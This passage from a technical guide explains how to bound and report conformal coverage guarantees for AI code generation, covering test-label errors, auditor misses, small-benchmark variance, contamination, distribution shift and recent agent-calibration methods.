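3. Compute an upper confidence limit for the share of all 1,000 tasks that are wrongly labelled and at or below the cutoff. With 95% confidence, four errors in 200 draws give a limit of 4.5%, and five give 5.2%.
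4. Keep the cheap labels below the uncertainty at which the fifth error appears, and have experts label the remaining tasks.

The limit is valid even if the uncertainty score is poor, but experts have to label fewer tasks when the score is good, because the errors then appear only at high uncertainty. The limits need no Bonferroni correction, because raising the cutoff can only add errors.

The result applies only to these 1,000 tasks, so a coverage guarantee for new tasks needs another step. For a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the PAC rule allows 84 misses among 1,000 correctly labelled tasks. Up to 50 labels may be wrong, and each could hide a miss, so the threshold should leave at most 84 − 50 = 34 misses according to the labels. Each of the two steps can fail with probability 5%, so the combined guarantee has 90% confidence. Limiting label errors to 2% would allow 64 misses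 and give smaller sets, but it would take more expert work.

The limit on label errors here is measured against the experts' judgement, unlike the limit in RisCoSet's selective execution, so it also covers faulty programs that pass the tests.

*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) corrects the estimated miss rate without changing the test-based labels. In the 250-set audit, the tests give a miss rate of 8%, but the audited sets imply that the true rate is 8.4 percentage points higher, or 16.4%. Recalibration would repeat this calculation on the calibration tasks at different thresholds and choose one at which an upper confidence bound on the corrected rate meets the target. The guarantee holds even if the test-based labels are often wrong, although the sets may then be large.

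### When the auditors are wrong

All these corrections assume that the auditors' judgements are correct. If auditors overlook faults, the corrected coverage is still too high. A second auditor can help estimate how many they overlook. Suppose the second auditor independently checks the same 60 apparent successes and finds five sets without a correct program. The first auditor also found four of these five, or 80%. If that rate holds for all such sets, the six that the first auditor found imply a total of 6/0.8 = 7.5, which lowers the estimated coverage from 83.6% to 81.3%.

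Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. The calculation assumes that the two auditors miss faults independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle faults, the true number is higher than 7.5. This risk is greater when the auditors are models, because they may share the misreadings of the model that wrote the programs.

Auditors may also trust the tests too much. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the software that checked coding agents' work, including 24 that caused false rejections and two that caused false passes. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. It is therefore safer to hide the test results from auditors and have them check the programs in random order, although this takes longer than starting with the programs that passed, which are the most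 likely to be correct.

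## Checking the data behind a coverage figure and reporting it

An audit can correct a coverage figure for errors in the tests. The corrected figure still comes from a limited number of tasks, often a single benchmark, and may not hold for other tasks.

### How much a small benchmark can establish

HumanEval has 164 tasks. If a study calibrates on half of them with a 90% target, the threshold is the 75th smallest of the 82 scores. Its true coverage is the share of all new tasks that score at or below it.

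Suppose the tasks are independent draws from one source and the scores are continuous. We can replace each calibration score with the share of new tasks that score at or below it. This gives 82 independent random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores were. The 75th smallest of them follows a distribution called Beta(75, 8), with a mean of 75/83, or 90.4%. In general, the k-th smallest of n scores gives Beta(k, n + 1 − k), whose standard deviation is

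√[k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))].

With 82 calibration tasks, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is 3.2 percentage points. Coverage is below 90% for about 42% of these sets and below 85% for about 6%. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that someone who calibrates once gets a single draw from this distribution.

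A study has to estimate this coverage on the other 82 tasks, which adds a sampling error of another 3.2 points. The variances add, so the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) gives its exact distribution. By that formula, measured coverage would fall below 85% in about one split in nine, even with a sound method.

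The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. The last column assumes as many test tasks as calibration tasks.

| Calibration tasks | Standard deviation of true coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 85% | Standard deviation of measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.2 points | 15% | 7.5 points |
| 82 | 3.2 points | 6% | 4.6 points |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | under 0.01% | 1.3 points |

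Marques also calculates that a study needs 90 calibration tasks for true coverage to be within five points of a 90% target with 90% probability, and 2,429 tasks for it to be within one point. A difference of two points between two HumanEval studies therefore means very little. Ties, which are common when the score is a number of draws, can only raise coverage.

### What repeated splits measure

Many studies split the same benchmark repeatedly and average the results. Xu and colleagues did this 100 times and called the splits "independent random trials". Averaging over 100 splits of HumanEval reduces the standard deviation of the result from 4.6 points to about 0.5. But every split uses the same 164 tasks, and any two test halves share 41 tasks on average.

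For ordinary split conformal prediction, this average contains no information about the tasks. A random split makes every arrangement of the ranks equally likely, so the expected coverage is 75/83 for any 164 tasks without tied scores.

The average is still useful for finding bugs. Angelopoulos and Bates advise comparing it with the theoretical value, because a mismatch probably means that the conformal procedure has a programming error. A common error in Python is to pass 0.9 directly to `numpy.quantile`, which takes a level rather than a rank. With 82 scores, the function by default returns the value at position 1 + 0.9 × 81 = 73.9, but the guarantee requires position 75. Coverage is then between 88.0% and 89.2% instead of 90.4%, a gap that 100 splits would usually reveal.

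*A level is not a rank* (Lalakiya, 2026) checked ten published software libraries for such errors. In one forecasting library, coverage was 2.8 to 5.6 points too low in three test cases where the code chose the wrong rank. In three others, the wrong formula happened to give the right rank, so coverage did not drop. Testing a library at a single calibration size can therefore miss the bug.

Unlike average coverage, set size and abstention depend on the tasks. Suppose a model fails to write a passing program within its budget on 25 of the 164 tasks. The estimated failure rate is 15%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. Reducing that error requires more tasks, however many splits are used.

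Average coverage is also a poor test of a PAC guarantee, which limits how often calibration leads to low coverage. With 82 calibration tasks, the PAC rule for 90% coverage at 90% confidence allows four misses. If the scores are continuous, true coverage then falls below 90% for 7.8% of calibration sets, within the 10% limit. But coverage measured on the other 82 tasks falls below 90% in about 12% of splits because the test half adds its own sampling error, so a valid method can appear to violate its guarantee.

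All these calculations assume that the researchers chose α before looking at the data. In *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) compare choosing it afterwards to p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable one. A study that tries five targets should report all five results. Gauthier and colleagues show that methods based on e-values let researchers choose α later, but the guarantee is modified and the sets are usually somewhat larger.

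### When new tasks differ from the calibration tasks

A random split makes the two halves of a benchmark exchangeable with each other, but not with the tasks that users will bring.

A coverage figure may be too high for new tasks because the model may have seen the benchmark during training. HumanEval's tasks and reference solutions have been public since 2021. Suppose a model has memorised many of them, so that each draw passes with probability 0.8, compared with 0.4 on new tasks of the same kind. Two draws then give a test-pass coverage of 1 − 0.2² = 96% on the benchmark but only 1 − 0.6² = 64% on new tasks. Measuring coverage on the test half of the benchmark doesn't reveal the problem, because the model has memorised that half too. Calibrating on tasks written after the model's training data ends is safer.

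Related tasks cause a different problem. Two bugs from the same repository often involve the same code and the same style of tests. Suppose 500 calibration tasks come from ten repositories, with 50 from each, and the misses within a repository have a correlation of 0.1. By the usual formula for clustered samples, these tasks are worth only about

500 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 85

independent ones. A random split also puts tasks from every repository in both halves, so it shows nothing about a new project. To test that, a study should keep each repository entirely in one half. Ten repositories are still a small sample of the world's software.

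A threshold calibrated for one model, prompt and temperature has no coverage guarantee for another. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses a related problem, forecasting agents' quality scores, and reports in its abstract that prediction intervals widened by 35% after new agent releases, then settled again.

That work used adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after every task, making later sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. At a 90% target, the adjustment for one miss offsets those for nine successes. The method can follow gradual changes without a new calibration set, but it requires checking after each task whether the set succeeded. For code, this means tests or a reviewer for every task, or at least for a random sample.

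Repository work differs from writing short functions in the task, the length of the program and the tests. Abstention rules sometimes worked less well even when transferred from one set of short Python functions to another. A calibration on HumanEval therefore gives no guarantee for repository patches.

Studies can also change the task population by leaving tasks out. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a method covers 92% of 477 tasks and would miss the other 23, its coverage of all 500 is 88%.

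### Benchmarks that have become too easy

On MBPP, GPT-4o mini's first program passed so often that calibration made a difference for only a few targets. Calibration makes even less difference with stronger models.

Suppose a model's first program passes on 95% of HumanEval tasks. A single draw then meets a 90% target, so no calibration is needed. A study of a higher target would have only about eight tasks on which the first program fails, with about four of those in the calibration half. Some of the eight failures may be due to faulty tests, so the study could measure flaws in the benchmark.

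Most coverage results for code come from older models such as Phi-2, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, so they do not show how large the sets would be, or how often a method would abstain, with a current model.

SWE-bench Verified is less saturated. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 72.6%, and that the paper's own method raised both rates by less than two points. But the benchmark's tests have the faults that earlier audits found, so a coverage study would need its own audit.

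### How an average hides failure on hard tasks

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and a method covers 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones. Its overall coverage is 90%, as promised, but it misses 19 times as often on hard tasks. If a team uses it on four hard tasks for every easy one, coverage falls to 84.6%.

Calibrating each group separately prevents this, but each threshold is then set using only that group's data. Splitting 82 calibration tasks into two groups of 41 raises the standard deviation of true coverage within each group from 3.2 points to 4.5. With five groups of about 16, each group's threshold is its highest score. With ten groups of about eight, no group has the nine scores that a 90% target requires, so the method must return the set of all programs every time. Software may not warn about this. Lalakiya tried 14 ways of calling conformal libraries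 with too few scores, and five returned an ordinary number without warning.

A study needs 90 calibration tasks per group, or 900 for ten groups, to keep every group's coverage within five points of the target with 90% probability. A PAC guarantee of 90% coverage at 90% confidence requires at least 22 tasks per group, and with 22 it allows no misses.

However, more data will not lower the error floor for the hard tasks. A study also has to group tasks by something known before the result, such as the repository, the length of the description or a predicted pass probability. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) reports coverage above 93% on "solvable" items, those the model can answer. This helps to explain why overall coverage fell short in some experiments, but a user with a new question does not know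 whether it is solvable. Despite the paper's title, its experiments used single questions and answers, not agents working through many steps.

### What conformal guarantees for agents cover

Researchers published several conformal methods for agents in 2026. The ones described here have guarantees, but none covers whether a set of repository patches contains a correct one.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CodeRescue*, control cost. When a cheap model's program fails its tests, CodeRescue chooses one of three actions: repair the program with the same model, start again with the same model, or pass the task to a stronger model. It gives each action a score and subtracts λ times the price, so a higher λ favours cheaper actions. Calibration then picks the smallest λ for which

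(n × average cost + highest possible cost) / (n + 1) ≤ budget.

This keeps the expected cost of a recovery attempt within the budget, on average over calibration sets. The share of problems solved has no guarantee and can go up or down as λ rises.

At one budget setting in the main experiment, CodeRescue solved 71.7% of the test problems for about 0.25 cents each, while always using the stronger model solved 68.6% for about 0.7 cents each. The problems came from five collections of contest problems and short programming tasks, not from repositories.

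The 71.7% success rate also seems to exclude the hardest failures. Of the 720 calibration and test problems, 28% could be solved only by the cheap model, 45% only by the stronger one, and 27% by either. These shares add up to 100%, so each problem could apparently be solved by at least one action. In the original collection, about 30% of all problems failed at first and could not be solved by any of the three actions, while roughly 20% failed at first but could be solved by at least one. If all initial failures were counted, the success rate would be about 29%. The cost guarantee likewise applies only to failures like those in the calibration set.

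*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents PROBE, a method that predicts an upper limit on the number of interactions an agent needs to succeed at a task. To avoid running every task to the end, PROBE follows only a random sample and gives each observed miss more weight. If it follows a task with probability 1/4, a miss counts as four. It then adjusts the limit using a form of adaptive conformal inference.

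In the software experiment, PROBE's coverage was close to its 90% target. The predicted outcome was "the number of logged agent interactions" in a recorded attempt, so the figure measures how well PROBE predicted the length of attempts, not how many produced a correct patch. Lotan and colleagues also assume that the check for success is reliable, and their guarantee holds on average over a stream of tasks.

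Other methods control different things again:

- *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) returns a run of consecutive steps that should contain the agent's decisive mistake.
- *CORA* (2026) limits how often an agent that operates a phone carries out harmful actions.
- *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) limits the risk that builds up as an agent retrieves information and uses tools.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues estimate uncertainty at each step a coding agent takes and have the agent try again when confidence is low. This raised the share of SWE-Rebench tasks solved at the first attempt by up to 15.6 points, but they don't claim a coverage guarantee in the abstract.

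*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists conformal guarantees without exchangeability as an open problem. Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so calibrating every step separately gives no guarantee for the whole attempt. *ToolChain-CRC* avoids this by treating each complete attempt as one example. Exchangeability then has to hold only between attempts, but an attempt with 100 steps provides only one calibration example.

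The same approach would work for sets of patches. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) tested eight patches from GPT-5.4 nano for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It reports how often at least one of the eight passed, but sets no coverage target. Those 4,000 patches could be used to calibrate how many to draw for a new task, up to a maximum of eight. The guarantee would apply to passing the benchmark's tests, on tasks from the same repositories.

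### What to report

Suppose the study behind the earlier 250-set audit used 200 calibration tasks and a budget of 25 programs, and returned an average of six distinct programs per task. The table lists what its report should include.

| Item | What to state | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What a set must contain to succeed | At least one program that passes the tests |
| Check | Which tests, and any changes to them | The benchmark's own tests, unchanged |
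| Set size | Average without abstentions, or share of code removed | Six distinct programs |
| Abstention | Abstention rate and usable coverage | No abstentions, so usable coverage is also 92% |
| Sampling budget | Most programs drawn for one task | 25 |
| Calibration size | Number of tasks, in total and per group or repository | 200, in one group |
| Guarantee | Target, type, and when the researchers chose it | 90%, marginal, chosen in advance |
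| Audit | How many sets, how chosen, and the result | 60 of 230 successes at random and all 20 misses; about 84% correctness coverage |
| Task population | Source, dates and exclusions, with the model, prompt and temperature | 250 random tasks from the calibration benchmark, none excluded |

An accurate summary of the result would be:

> We calibrated on 200 tasks for a marginal test-pass guarantee of 90%. On 250 other tasks from the same benchmark, 92% of the sets contained a program that passed the tests. The sets held six programs on average, and the method never abstained. We estimate from an audit of 80 sets that 84% of sets contain a correct program, with an approximate 95% lower confidence bound of 77%. These figures apply to this model, prompt and temperature.

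An overstated version would be:

> Our method guarantees correct code for 92% of programming tasks.

The method guaranteed 90% coverage, and the researchers measured 92%. Both figures refer to programs that pass the tests. Coverage for correct programs is about eight points lower, according to the audit. The user gets six programs and still has to find a correct one among them. "Programming tasks" should be "tasks from this benchmark", since the study tested no others.
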